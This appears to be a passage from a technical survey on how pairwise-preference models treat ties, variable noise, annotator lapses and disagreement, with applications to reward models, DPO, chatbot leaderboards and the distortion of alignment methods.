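Counting ties as half makes the two preferences look equally strong. Davidson's model makes the first more than twice as strong as the second, because the people who expressed a preference favoured A by four to one. For a single pair, Davidson's model gives the same result as dropping the ties. With many pairs and a common ν, frequent ties also count as evidence that two options are close. The Rao-Kupper and draw-margin models fall between Davidson's model and counting ties as half.

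One way to choose among these treatments is to ask the 50 people who declared a tie to pick an answer anyway. If they choose at random, about 25 will pick A, and the total will be 65 for A and 35 for B. If they follow the weak preference that Rao and Kupper's model assumes they have, about 31 will pick A, for a total of 71. If they split four to one like the other 50, 40 will pick A, for a total of 80. Under the ordinary logistic link, these totals correspond to gaps of 0.62, 0.90 and 1.39. Forcing a choice therefore weakens the measured preference only if people without a clear preference choose more randomly than the model assumes.

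Counting ties as half often changes the results very little. Zermelo gave half a point for each draw when he rated the players in a New York chess tournament. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reports that a modern model which predicts draws explicitly gives nearly the same ratings. If draws are about equally common for all pairs of players, counting them as half shrinks all the gaps between ratings by similar proportions, which mostly changes the unit. The worked example is different because one pair ties often and the other never does.

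### How much a forced choice shrinks the gap

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the consequences for reward models if Rao and Kupper's model is right and people toss a coin whenever they would have declared a tie. The probability of choosing A is then

½F(gap − α) + ½F(gap + α).

The curve rises everywhere, but near zero it rises more slowly than the logistic. When θ is 3, its slope at zero is 0.19 instead of 0.25. This shallower section is the semiorder's flat stretch, smoothed by noise. If equal options tie more than about 58% of the time, the curve is not steepest at zero.

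A reward model fitted to these choices with the ordinary logistic link underestimates every gap, by at most ln((1 + θ²)/2θ). With a θ of 5, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.58 and a true gap of 4 becomes 3.08. Small gaps shrink proportionally more, so the larger gap appears 5.3 times the size of the smaller one instead of four times. Liu and colleagues argue that this matters in practice because reward models assign small gaps to most pairs. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, ten reward models from an earlier project assigned, on average, 83.6% of pairs a gap between −0.6 and 2.94.

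The size of the bias depends on how often people would declare a tie. A θ of 5 means two equally good answers tie two thirds of the time. If they tie only 35% of the time, which is closer to what chatbot voters do, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.89 and a true gap of 4 becomes 3.76. Most of this shrinkage is a change of unit, so relative strengths are only slightly distorted.

Liu and colleagues tested a correction to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains an AI system on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO computes an answer's reward from how much more likely the system has become to produce it since training began, then passes the gap between two answers' rewards through the logistic link. The correction adjusts this gap for the assumed coin tosses. When θ was 5, it raised a small language model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 53.3% to 60.4%. With a larger model,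 two AI judges preferred the corrected system's answers in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons where they picked a winner.

These gains don't show that the annotators chose at random. HH-RLHF contains no recorded ties, so Liu and colleagues couldn't estimate θ from it. They asked two language models which pairs were equally good. One identified only 847 pairs and the other 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2% of the data. If those labels are right, θ is probably far below 5. The correction resembles an existing method that adds an offset to the reward gap, and the offset may have helped for reasons unrelated to indifference.

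### Training on tied pairs

People often declare ties when they are allowed to. *TODO* (2024), which proposes another three-way version of DPO, reports many ties in common preference datasets and in public contests between chatbots. Developers often discard such pairs. Chen and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers left out pairs of similar answers when they trained with DPO, and that Qwen2's developers paired only the best and worst of several answers.

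To test the effect of discarding ties, Chen and colleagues trained a translation system. For each Chinese sentence they generated 32 English translations and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse, which supports the developers' habit of discarding ties. When they kept the tied pairs but replaced the logistic link with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's model, quality returned to the level of DPO without ties, and the system stayed closer to the model it started from. Experiments on French translation and on summaries gave similar results.

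The clearest benefit was in the reward gaps. In one setting, the system trained only on clear pairs gave new clear pairs an average gap of 8.2. On new tied pairs, the average gap was only 0.7, but the standard deviation was 13.2, so the system strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations, in either direction. With Rao and Kupper's model, the standard deviation on tied pairs fell to 1.3. Forcing choices on tied pairs adds coin tosses to the data, which shrink the gaps, whereas discarding ties leaves little in the data to keep the gaps between similar answers small. An automatic score decided which translations were tied, so the experiment doesn't show how people's own ties would affect training.

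*Reward Lightning* (2026) describes the same problem in a reward model for generated video. Plain Bradley-Terry often gives tied videos sizeable gaps in reward. The paper instead uses a model that allows ties, with the tie parameter set to 5, which brings these gaps close to zero.

Tie handling seems to matter less when ties mean exact equality. *RENEW* (2026) trains models to predict what happens in simple puzzle environments. A program compares pairs of predictions and declares a tie only if their errors are identical. *RENEW* tested both leaving ties out and labelling them 0.5, which pulls the reward gap towards zero. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties lowered a baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised RENEW's from 0.078 to 0.085. Most differences across the three environments were within the margin of error. Because the program can detect any difference in error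 and compare any two predictions, the result covers only exact equality, one of the three reasons for an even split.

### Ties on chatbot leaderboards

LMArena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, uses the Bradley-Terry model for all its leaderboards and, according to Bakshi and colleagues, counts a tie as half a win. *Model Rankings*, a leaderboard from the German research institute MPI-SWS, excludes ties from its win rates. A chatbot with 40 wins, 50 ties and 10 losses against a rival would score 65% by the first method and 80% by the second.

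Arena voters can also say that both answers are bad. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a recoded set of Arena votes, codes a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. An analyst who fits a link function to these values would count a rejection of both answers as a preference for one of them.

Ties can make a ranking less precise even when they are coded consistently. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings performed poorly when a large fraction of comparisons were draws. The systems were hard to separate, and a stable ranking required many more comparisons.

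Bakshi and colleagues measured how much the treatment of ties affects their finding that votes between related chatbots are unusually decisive. The table shows how many times faster the log-odds rise with the score gap for related chatbots than for unrelated ones.

| Pair of chatbots | Ties dropped | Ties counted as half | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
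| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Others from one company | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each chatbot hides much of the effect because related chatbots tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, compared with 35% of votes between unrelated chatbots. For versions of the same model, the result also depends on which votes count as ties. Davidson's model gives 1.21 when all ties are included and 1.43 when only plain ties are.

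A draw margin can explain why related chatbots tie more often and why the better one wins more of the remaining votes, provided they share much of their noise. If the gap between two unrelated chatbots is 0.3 and the draw margin is 0.47, both measured in standard deviations of the noise between them, they tie 35% of the time and the better one wins 66% of the remaining votes. If related chatbots have the same gap and margin but 27% less noise, they tie 45% of the time, because more of the perceived differences fall within the margin. The better one wins 74% of the remaining votes, because large errors in the other's favour become rarer. These inputs are invented, but the resulting tie rates are close to those in the data.

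The models described so far also assume that the chance of a tie depends only on the gap in quality between the two options, not on how good they both are. But two evenly matched strong chess players draw more often than two evenly matched beginners. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) drops this assumption, and Bakshi and colleagues allow each chatbot its own tendency to tie. On a random sample of held-out votes, their corrections for related chatbots improved predictions by less than 0.1%, and nearly all of that improvement came from predicting ties better.

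Tang and colleagues doubt that a tie is good evidence of the size of the gap. They worked through three sets of arena votes in date order, predicting each result from the current ratings. Draws made up 30% to 40% of the votes. They then repeated the exercise without updating the ratings after draws, but still predicted the draws. Accuracy rose in relative terms by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain did not come just from using fewer votes.

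Draws seem to depend mostly on the question. A language model rated 3,000 of the questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on questions with a difficulty of 0, and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. Two chatbots that both answer an easy factual question correctly will tie even if one is much better at hard questions. The difference between the chatbots' ratings had almost no effect, except that draws were 4% to 11% less likely in the tenth of votes with the largest differences.

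That last finding is only weak evidence against the tie models. If equal chatbots tie 35% of the time, Davidson's model predicts that chatbots with a gap of 1 still tie 32% of the time, although the better one wins 73% of the decided votes. This relative drop of about 8% is well within the range that Tang and colleagues found. Rao and Kupper's model predicts a steeper fall, to 28%. The effect of easy questions is harder to explain with either model, because both use the same tie parameter for every question.

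## Noise that differs from one question to the next

The simple logistic and probit models use one noise scale for every pair of options and every annotator, just as the tie models use one tie parameter for every question. If the noise varies, a 75% majority on one question can reflect a much larger utility gap than a 75% majority on another.

### Paris plus a dollar

Suppose people split evenly between a free trip to Paris and a free trip to Rome. Nearly everyone, say 99%, would choose the Paris trip plus a dollar over the Paris trip alone. Under the logistic link, the gap in utility is 4.60 between the two Paris options and 0 between Paris and Rome. The gap between Paris plus a dollar and Rome is therefore also 4.60, so 99% of people should choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome. In reality, a dollar would change few people's choice between the two cities. Every other link makes the same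 false prediction, because adding a gap of zero changes nothing under any of them.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces the argument to a 1958 paper by the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. In a version by the statistician Leonard Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child still can't decide when a bell is added to the bicycle, but would immediately choose a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky replaced the bicycle and pony with trips to Paris and Rome.

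The puzzle disappears if the noise differs between pairs. Suppose the noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $300 between Paris and Rome but only 43 cents between the two Paris trips. People then choose Paris with the extra dollar over plain Paris 99% of the time, while the dollar raises the share choosing Paris over Rome only from 50% to 50.1%. An analyst who assumed $300 of noise for both pairs would conclude from the 99% that people value the extra dollar at about $700.

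### Why similar options are easier to compare

The two Paris trips share a city, a hotel and a flight. A person's feelings about these on a given day affect both trips equally, so they cancel out when the two are compared, as a dislike of sharing a vehicle did for the red and blue buses.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers an explanation based on trade-offs, dividing the utility gap between two options by the sum of their absolute differences on each attribute. Suppose one flat is better than another by 5 units on location and worse by 3 on size. The gap is 2 and the differences total 8, so the ratio is 0.25. If the flat is instead better by 2 on location and equal on size, the gap is still 2, but the ratio is 1, the highest possible. People should therefore choose the better flat more reliably in the second case.

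*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews work by Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini, who suggested that when options are similar in one respect, people focus more on how they differ in others. If two jobs pay about the same, a difference in commuting time matters more than it otherwise would. On this account, similarity also makes choices more lopsided, but it does so by enlarging the utility gap and need not reduce the noise.

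Tversky and Edward Russo tested the effect of similarity in 1969, in a task with a correct answer. They showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. The ten rectangles came in five sizes and two shapes, one five times as tall as it was wide and the other one and a half times. When a slightly larger rectangle appeared beside a smaller one of similar shape, 85% of answers were correct. When the smaller one had the same area as before but a different shape, 67% were correct.

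The difference in area was the same in both cases. But the logistic link converts the frequencies of 85% and 67% into gaps of 1.73 and 0.71, so the first difference appears 2.4 times as large as the second. The probit link gives almost the same ratio. Any rising curve assigns different gaps to different frequencies, so no link with a single noise scale can recover the equal differences in area.

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, fitted a model to 3,744 choices from this experiment. They split the difference between two options into a part that changes their value, v, and a part that doesn't, h, and set

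P(A over B) = F(v / √(v² + h²)).

A larger v makes the comparison easier and a larger h makes it harder. The estimated h was 0.053 for a pair with the same shape and 0.269, about five times as large, for a pair with different shapes.

Choices between gambles show the same pattern. In a 2012 experiment that He and Natenzon describe, 21 Caltech students chose between a risky gamble and a safer one. The experimenters had adjusted the safer gamble until each student was roughly indifferent between the two. A third gamble was clearly better than the safer one. The students chose it over the safer gamble 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78%. If the noise had the same scale in every question, the two figures should have been about equal.

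Such results violate strong stochastic transitivity, which holds under any link with a single noise scale. Rieskamp and colleagues report violations in 25% of triples in a study of monetary gambles, 26% in a study of gambles for cigarettes, and 46% in a study where people picked which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. Chance must account for some of these violations, since frequencies estimated from few choices can break the rule even when the true probabilities obey it. Chance is a less likely explanation for the results with rectangles and gambles, where the violations vary with how similar the options are.

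### A noise scale for each pair

The obvious remedy is to let the noise depend on the pair:

P(A over B) = F((u_A − u_B) / d(A, B)).

He and Natenzon study the case in which d behaves like a distance, so that d from A to C is never more than d from A to B plus d from B to C. They call this class of models *moderate utility*. It includes the probit with correlated errors and the nested logit.

It also includes Tversky's *elimination by aspects*, in which only the features that the options don't share affect the choice. If Paris's unique features are worth 100 in total, Rome's are worth the same, and the dollar is worth 1, Paris plus a dollar beats Rome with probability 101/201, or 50.2%. Paris plus a dollar always beats Paris alone, because the dollar is the only feature the two don't share.

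Moderate utility makes exactly one testable prediction, as He and Natenzon prove. If A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C more often than the smaller of those two frequencies, unless all three frequencies are equal. If the two frequencies are 60% and 80%, A must beat C more than 60% of the time, whereas strong transitivity requires at least 80%. The Paris example, the rectangles and the Caltech gambles all satisfy the weaker condition.

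Without the distance requirement, the model can fit almost any data. In the earlier example with 75, 60 and 80 wins, no logistic utilities reproduced all three counts. If each pair can have its own noise scale, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce them with scales of 0.91 for A and B, 2.47 for B and C, and 1.44 for A and C. Utilities of 10, 1 and 0 also work, with other noise scales. He and Natenzon prove that evenly spaced utilities can fit any set of frequencies, provided the majorities form a consistent ranking, so a good fit is no evidence of how strong the preferences are. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains how to test whether difficulty behaves like a distance. If it does, A against C can't be arbitrarily hard when A against B and B against C are both easy.

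Even with the distance requirement, choices among a finite set of options don't determine the utilities, the distances and the link separately. An analyst needs further assumptions, such as that utilities are weighted sums of measured attributes.

### More noise or a smaller gap

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Suppose researchers fit a conditional logit to commuters' choices in two cities. The estimated weights are −0.05 per minute of travel and −0.25 per dollar in the first city, and −0.10 and −0.50 in the second. Commuters in the second city seem to care twice as much about both time and money, but the model would give the same estimates if they cared as much as commuters in the first city and their choices contained half as much noise.

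Two data sets with different amounts of noise will give different estimated weights even if the true weights are identical. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned that marketing researchers often overlooked this and proposed a two-step test. The analyst first fits both data sets together, requiring all the weights in one to be the same multiple of those in the other. If this fits about as well as two separate models, the analyst then tests whether the multiple is 1.

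In the example, a common multiple of 2 fits perfectly, and a dollar is worth five minutes in both cities. If only the weight on cost had doubled, the test could have detected a real difference in priorities. The test can't rule out that commuters in the second city feel twice as strongly about both time and money, because that would produce the same choices as halving the noise. With a single pair of options there is only one gap, so there is no pattern of weights to compare.

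People also differ in consistency. Rieskamp and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by John Hey, in which 53 people made the same 100 choices between gambles in five sessions. The share of choices that a participant reversed ranged from 1% to 21%. If all pairs had the same gap for a given person, then under the logistic link the gap would be 5.3 for the most consistent participant and 2.0 for the least. The most consistent participant may have had stronger preferences or just paid closer attention. Hey's participants also couldn't say that they were indifferent, so some reversals may have come from choosing at random when they had no preference.

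Economists have built models in which both the weights and the noise scale vary from person to person. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, show that none of the models they examined separates these two kinds of variation. If people who care a lot about time also tend to care a lot about cost, their choices look less noisy. A model that allows only the noise scale to vary will fit this pattern as a difference in noise.

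### Lapses

Some choices have nothing to do with the options. A person may press the wrong key or click through a survey without reading it. If this happens with probability r and the person then picks at random,

P(A over B) = (1 − r) F(gap) + r/2.

With a *lapse rate* r of 0.1, even an infinitely better option wins only 95% of the time, so a majority of 94% is close to the ceiling. Solving for F gives (0.94 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 98.9%, which corresponds to a logistic gap of 4.5. Without lapses, the same 94% would mean a gap of 2.75.

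| Observed majority | No lapses | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.83 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 2.92 | 4.49 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 4.57 | none |

Lapses barely affect moderate majorities, but they can change the estimated strength of a near-unanimous preference more than switching from logistic to probit does. Correcting for lapses is also sensitive to sampling error. With 100 votes, a 94% majority has a standard error of 2.4 points, and one more vote for A would raise the estimated strength from 4.5 to infinity.

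Psychophysicists routinely allow for lapses when they fit curves to an observer's answers. In 2001 Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill showed that assuming a lapse rate of zero can badly distort the fitted curve, because a few careless mistakes on easy trials make the observer look less sensitive. They recommended estimating the rate but limiting it to a few percent. Experimenters can also include trials so easy that any mistake on them must be a lapse.

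An early system trained on human comparisons had a lapse term as well. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught AI systems to play video games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. They used the logistic link but assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people's chance of making a mistake doesn't fall to zero, however large the difference in reward.

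The standard loss for today's reward models doesn't include a lapse rate. If the model scores one answer 8 points above the other and the annotator picks the lower-scored one, the loss is 8.0. With a lapse rate of 10%, it would be about 3.0 and could never go much higher, so a single careless vote would have little influence on a confident model.

*Label smoothing*, a common option in later training software, also addresses unreliable labels, but it shrinks the gap instead of widening it. It treats each recorded choice as, say, 95% certain and trains the model towards that probability instead of 100%. If 94 of 100 annotators pick A, smoothing lowers the best-fitting gap from 2.75 to 2.15, whereas the 10% lapse model raises it to 4.5. Smoothing doesn't recover the preference strength that lapses conceal, though it may well make training more stable.

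*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests how lapses affect reward models trained on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" or "much better". In one condition, it replaces between 25% and 100% of the training labels with arbitrary ones to imitate fatigue or inattention. In another, it moves labels up or down by one grade, which largely preserves the strength of the preference. These rates are simulation settings, not estimates of how often real annotators lapse.

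### Uneven noise in AI preference data

Estimates of label noise vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. It adds that disagreement is greater on complex or ambiguous prompts, so a single rate for a whole dataset would also be inaccurate.

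The two highest figures probably reflect more than carelessness. A coin toss would produce the wrong label half the time, so if 47.8% of SHP's labels were simply mistakes, the labels would be almost worthless. Many of the noisy labels may come from pairs of answers that are about equally good, or that people judge by different standards.

If noise rises with difficulty, an ordinary reward model will underestimate utility gaps on hard questions. Suppose the utility gap is 2 for both a pair of short answers and a pair of long essays, but the essays have twice the noise. Annotators pick the better short answer 88% of the time and the better essay 73% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of 2 for the short answers and 1 for the essays.

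Noise also varies between annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that the standard model assumes everyone chooses the same way. A common extension gives each annotator a "rationality" parameter, which multiplies the reward gap and so acts as the inverse of a noise scale. Because each person has only one such parameter, this extension can't represent an annotator who is reliable on cooking but unreliable on law.

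*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much annotators' judgments varied within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset, relative to a random baseline for each person. Most annotators varied less than their baseline. Inconsistency ranged continuously across annotators rather than dividing them into a careful group and a careless one, so removing a few of the least consistent annotators would leave much of the variation in place.

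*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) goes further and gives each answer its own mean reward r and standard deviation s. With independent normal errors,

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

which is Thurstone's Case III with a neural network supplying the numbers. As before, comparisons leave the unit of reward open, here separately for each question, since annotators normally compare answers to the same question. The method therefore adds *anchor labels*, which apply to single answers instead of pairs.

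In a simulation with 10,000 training comparisons and five votes on each, the version with two anchors predicted choices best overall and came closest to the true means and standard deviations. It became less accurate as the anchor labels got noisier, but still did better than the same model without anchors. The simulated votes had the kind of noise the model assumes, so the result shows that a model with anchors can recover varying noise, but not whether human noise has this form.

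### What a different link could fix

A different link can handle a constant lapse rate. The formula with r in it is itself a link, a rising curve that levels off below 100%. The analyst still has to know r, and may not be able to infer it from the data, because a few lapses can make normal noise look logistic.

A different link can also account for noise that varies independently of the options. Suppose half the annotators have a noise scale of 0.5 and the other half a scale of 2, and both halves judge every pair. Their pooled votes favour the better option 75% of the time when the gap is 1, and 94% of the time when it is 4. The ordinary logistic link would make the second gap 2.5 times the first. Averaging the two groups' curves produces a link that gives the correct ratio of 4. This stops working if the careful annotators get the hard questions, because each kind of question would then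 need its own curve.

When the noise depends on the pair, as it did for the rectangles, no single link can describe all the choices. We also can't tell from any link whether a group's choices are lopsided because its preferences are strong or because its noise is low.

Prices can help with both of these problems because, when noise is symmetric, an even split means the utility gap is zero, regardless of the noise scale or how often people lapse. If 99% of people prefer Paris plus a dollar to plain Paris when the first option is free, but they split evenly when it costs a dollar, the gap is worth one dollar. This works only if the charge affects the utilities without making the comparison harder. Annotators don't pay for the AI answers they compare, so their votes contain no such reference point.

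## Disagreement between people read as weak preference

When 60% of annotators pick answer A and 40% pick answer B, the logistic link gives a utility gap of 0.41. This is a fair description if every annotator slightly prefers A and wavers. But a reward model fitted to the pooled votes gives the same gap if 60% of annotators would always pick A and the other 40% would always pick B, even though none of them has a weak preference.

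### Asking the same person twice

If these annotators judge the same pair again, all of them will repeat their first answer if they are firm, but 52% will (0.6² + 0.4²) if they waver independently each time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small check of this kind, in which people compared AI answers that might draw on stored information about them. In 75 repeated comparisons, they preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. Ignoring ties, this is the rate we would expect if each person had an 80% chance of picking a favoured answer each time. People who had first called an answer "much better" repeated their choice more often than those who had called it "slightly better" (73.9% against 58.6%), though with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

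*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that in widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. PRISM has some repeats, and one of its annotators scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another.

The reasons for disagreement give indirect evidence. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators favoured different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of these pairs and found that length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long.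 Disagreement over such a pair looks like a difference in taste, although people with no settled taste in length could produce the same votes.

Developers often replace the individual votes with the majority's choice before training, so a 60–40 split looks unanimous. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way gave divisive pairs reward gaps similar to those for pairs annotators agreed on. Training on every vote didn't solve the problem. These models still represented disagreement as a fairly strong preference, whereas an ideal pooled fit would represent it as a weak one.

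### A strong minority

Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 5 units, and everyone's choices have logistic noise with a scale of 1. On average, B is better by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 units. People in the majority pick A 73.1% of the time, and those in the minority pick it 0.7% of the time. A therefore wins 51.4% of the pooled votes, and the logistic fit puts A ahead by 0.055 units.

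The next table varies the strength of the minority's preference and keeps everything else the same.

| Minority's preference for B | A's lead in average utility | A's share of votes | A's lead in the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 54.8% | 0.191 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 51.4% | 0.055 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.047 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.047 |

The link function is nearly flat at large utility gaps, so a minority that already picks B 99% of the time can hardly pick it more often. A therefore stays ahead however strongly that minority prefers B.

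Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use a similar example and derive how much weight the pooled fit gives each person. If the differences between the options' features are normally distributed, the fit is proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. A choice made with probability p has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.197 for someone who picks A 73.1% of the time and 0.007 for someone who picks it 0.7% of the time, so the people with the firmest preferences get the least weight.

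Another link wouldn't fix this, because a choice probability can't go above 100%, so every link must eventually level off. If the link were a straight line over the full range of people's gaps, the vote share would depend only on the average gap. For example, if each unit of preference raised a person's chance of picking A by one twelfth, A would win 43.3% of the votes, and the fit would correctly favour B.

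### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already proved that a pooled logistic fit ranks any number of options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the votes against the others. This follows because, as mentioned earlier, a logistic fit ranks options by total wins when every pair is compared equally often.

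Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

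Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because different utilities can produce the same votes. In the table above, a minority preference of 10 produces almost the same votes as one of 100, and a slightly different majority would make the votes identical.

A Borda count can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally large groups of readers. The first gives long summaries a utility of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second swaps the utilities of long and short summaries. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones 1, but medium summaries win the Borda count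 with 50.3% of the votes against either rival.

The result also depends on which options people compare most often. Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of different groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of them, the Borda ranking depended on how often each option served as the alternative, and for 136 the winner did too. This dependence would remain even with unlimited votes.

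### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a method's *distortion*. This is the highest average utility any system could achieve divided by the average utility of the system the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. Each person's utility for each answer lies between 0 and 1. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

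Economists and computer scientists had used this measure, distortion, for elections in which people report fixed rankings. A voter who barely prefers A to B then casts the same vote as one who strongly prefers A, so distortion can grow without limit as options are added. When choices are noisy, the first voter will often pick B and the second rarely will, so A's share of the votes depends partly on how strongly people feel. In an ideal case that Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia described in 2011, each person votes for an option with probability equal to its utility to them, and the vote totals then estimate total utility without bias.

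Logistic choices fall short of this ideal because the link bends. Let G be the largest gap that anyone can have, measured on the logistic scale. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (G/2) × (1 + e^(−G)) ÷ (1 − e^(−G)).

D is the link's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and G. When choices are very noisy, G is small and the link is almost straight between 0 and G, so D is close to 1. When choices are nearly deterministic, D is about G/2. If people pick the worst answer over the best 1% of the time, G is 4.6 and D is 2.34.

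The worst case is again a minority with a strong preference. Suppose G is 4.6 and 2.3% of people give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. Everyone else gives A a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.01. Votes then split evenly between every pair of answers, so they can't distinguish A from the rest, even though its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other answer.

Gölz and colleagues compare the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with *Nash learning from human feedback*. RLHF trains an AI system to earn a high score from a reward model. Nash learning uses the vote shares directly to find a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. The table gives each method's distortion with and without a limit on how far training can move the system from its starting point.

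| Method | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | more than D, at most D² | can grow exponentially with G |
| Nash learning | D | D |

With G at 4.6, D² is 5.5. A case based on their proof shows why the limit makes RLHF worse. Suppose 5% of people give B a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the other 95% give C a utility of 1, A 0.22 and B 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between C and either A or B. B wins 5.9% of its comparisons with C and A wins 5.1%, so the reward model scores B above A. If the system rarely produced C before training and the limit keeps C rare, training shifts the system's output from A towards B. Yet A has about four times B's average utility and would win 70% of direct comparisons with it.

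This time the flat part of the link hides the majority's preference, because the majority likes both A and B much less than C. The proof depends on the mismatch between the answers people compared and those the system can give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. They also show that its distortion has no upper limit if the pairs are not drawn independently.

A system can do well on average and still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to systems with access to each user's group memberships. Using one comparison per person, their method achieves the same bound D for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. For a group whose members share a favourite answer, distortion approaches 1 if the system is allowed to give that answer every time.

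Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, grouping people by characteristics such as age, expertise and working from home. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning, which learns one policy for everyone, left the worst-served group worse off than no learning. The researchers simulated the comparisons from the ratings and chose the groups after seeing some of the data, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

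### Methods that keep track of disagreement

Knowing which votes came from the same person helps even without knowing who that person is. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of votes by the same annotator to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people, and then correct DPO for that variation. In the example with the strong minority, the average gap is −0.8, so A would win 31.0% of the votes if everyone had the same gap. The correction raises the prediction to 61.7%, while the true figure is 51.4%. It moves the prediction in the right direction but overshoots when some preferences are very strong.

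Shirali and colleagues also found an exact method, which requires a vote from every type of person on each pair and uses only the unanimous cases. It works because the log-odds of everyone picking A rather than everyone picking B equal the sum of their gaps. In panels of ten people, with seven from the mild majority and three from the strong minority, the gaps add up to −8, so unanimous panels pick B about 3,000 times as often as A, correctly showing that B is better on average. But only one panel in 10,000 is unanimous. They prove that with more than three types, any exact method that trains the system directly on such votes must discard the cases where people disagree.

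Aouad and colleagues' method needs only anonymous votes, but it assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that assumption, the majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility, so they fit the reward model to predict as many votes as possible and ignore the size of each majority. In tests on simulated people modelled on real ones, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method would still choose A in the strong-minority example, where the spread is not symmetric.

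Other methods learn a distribution of rewards for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a normal distribution and a set of probabilities over fixed reward levels. They tested both on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict between these judgments, even though no label recorded it. In the normal version, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

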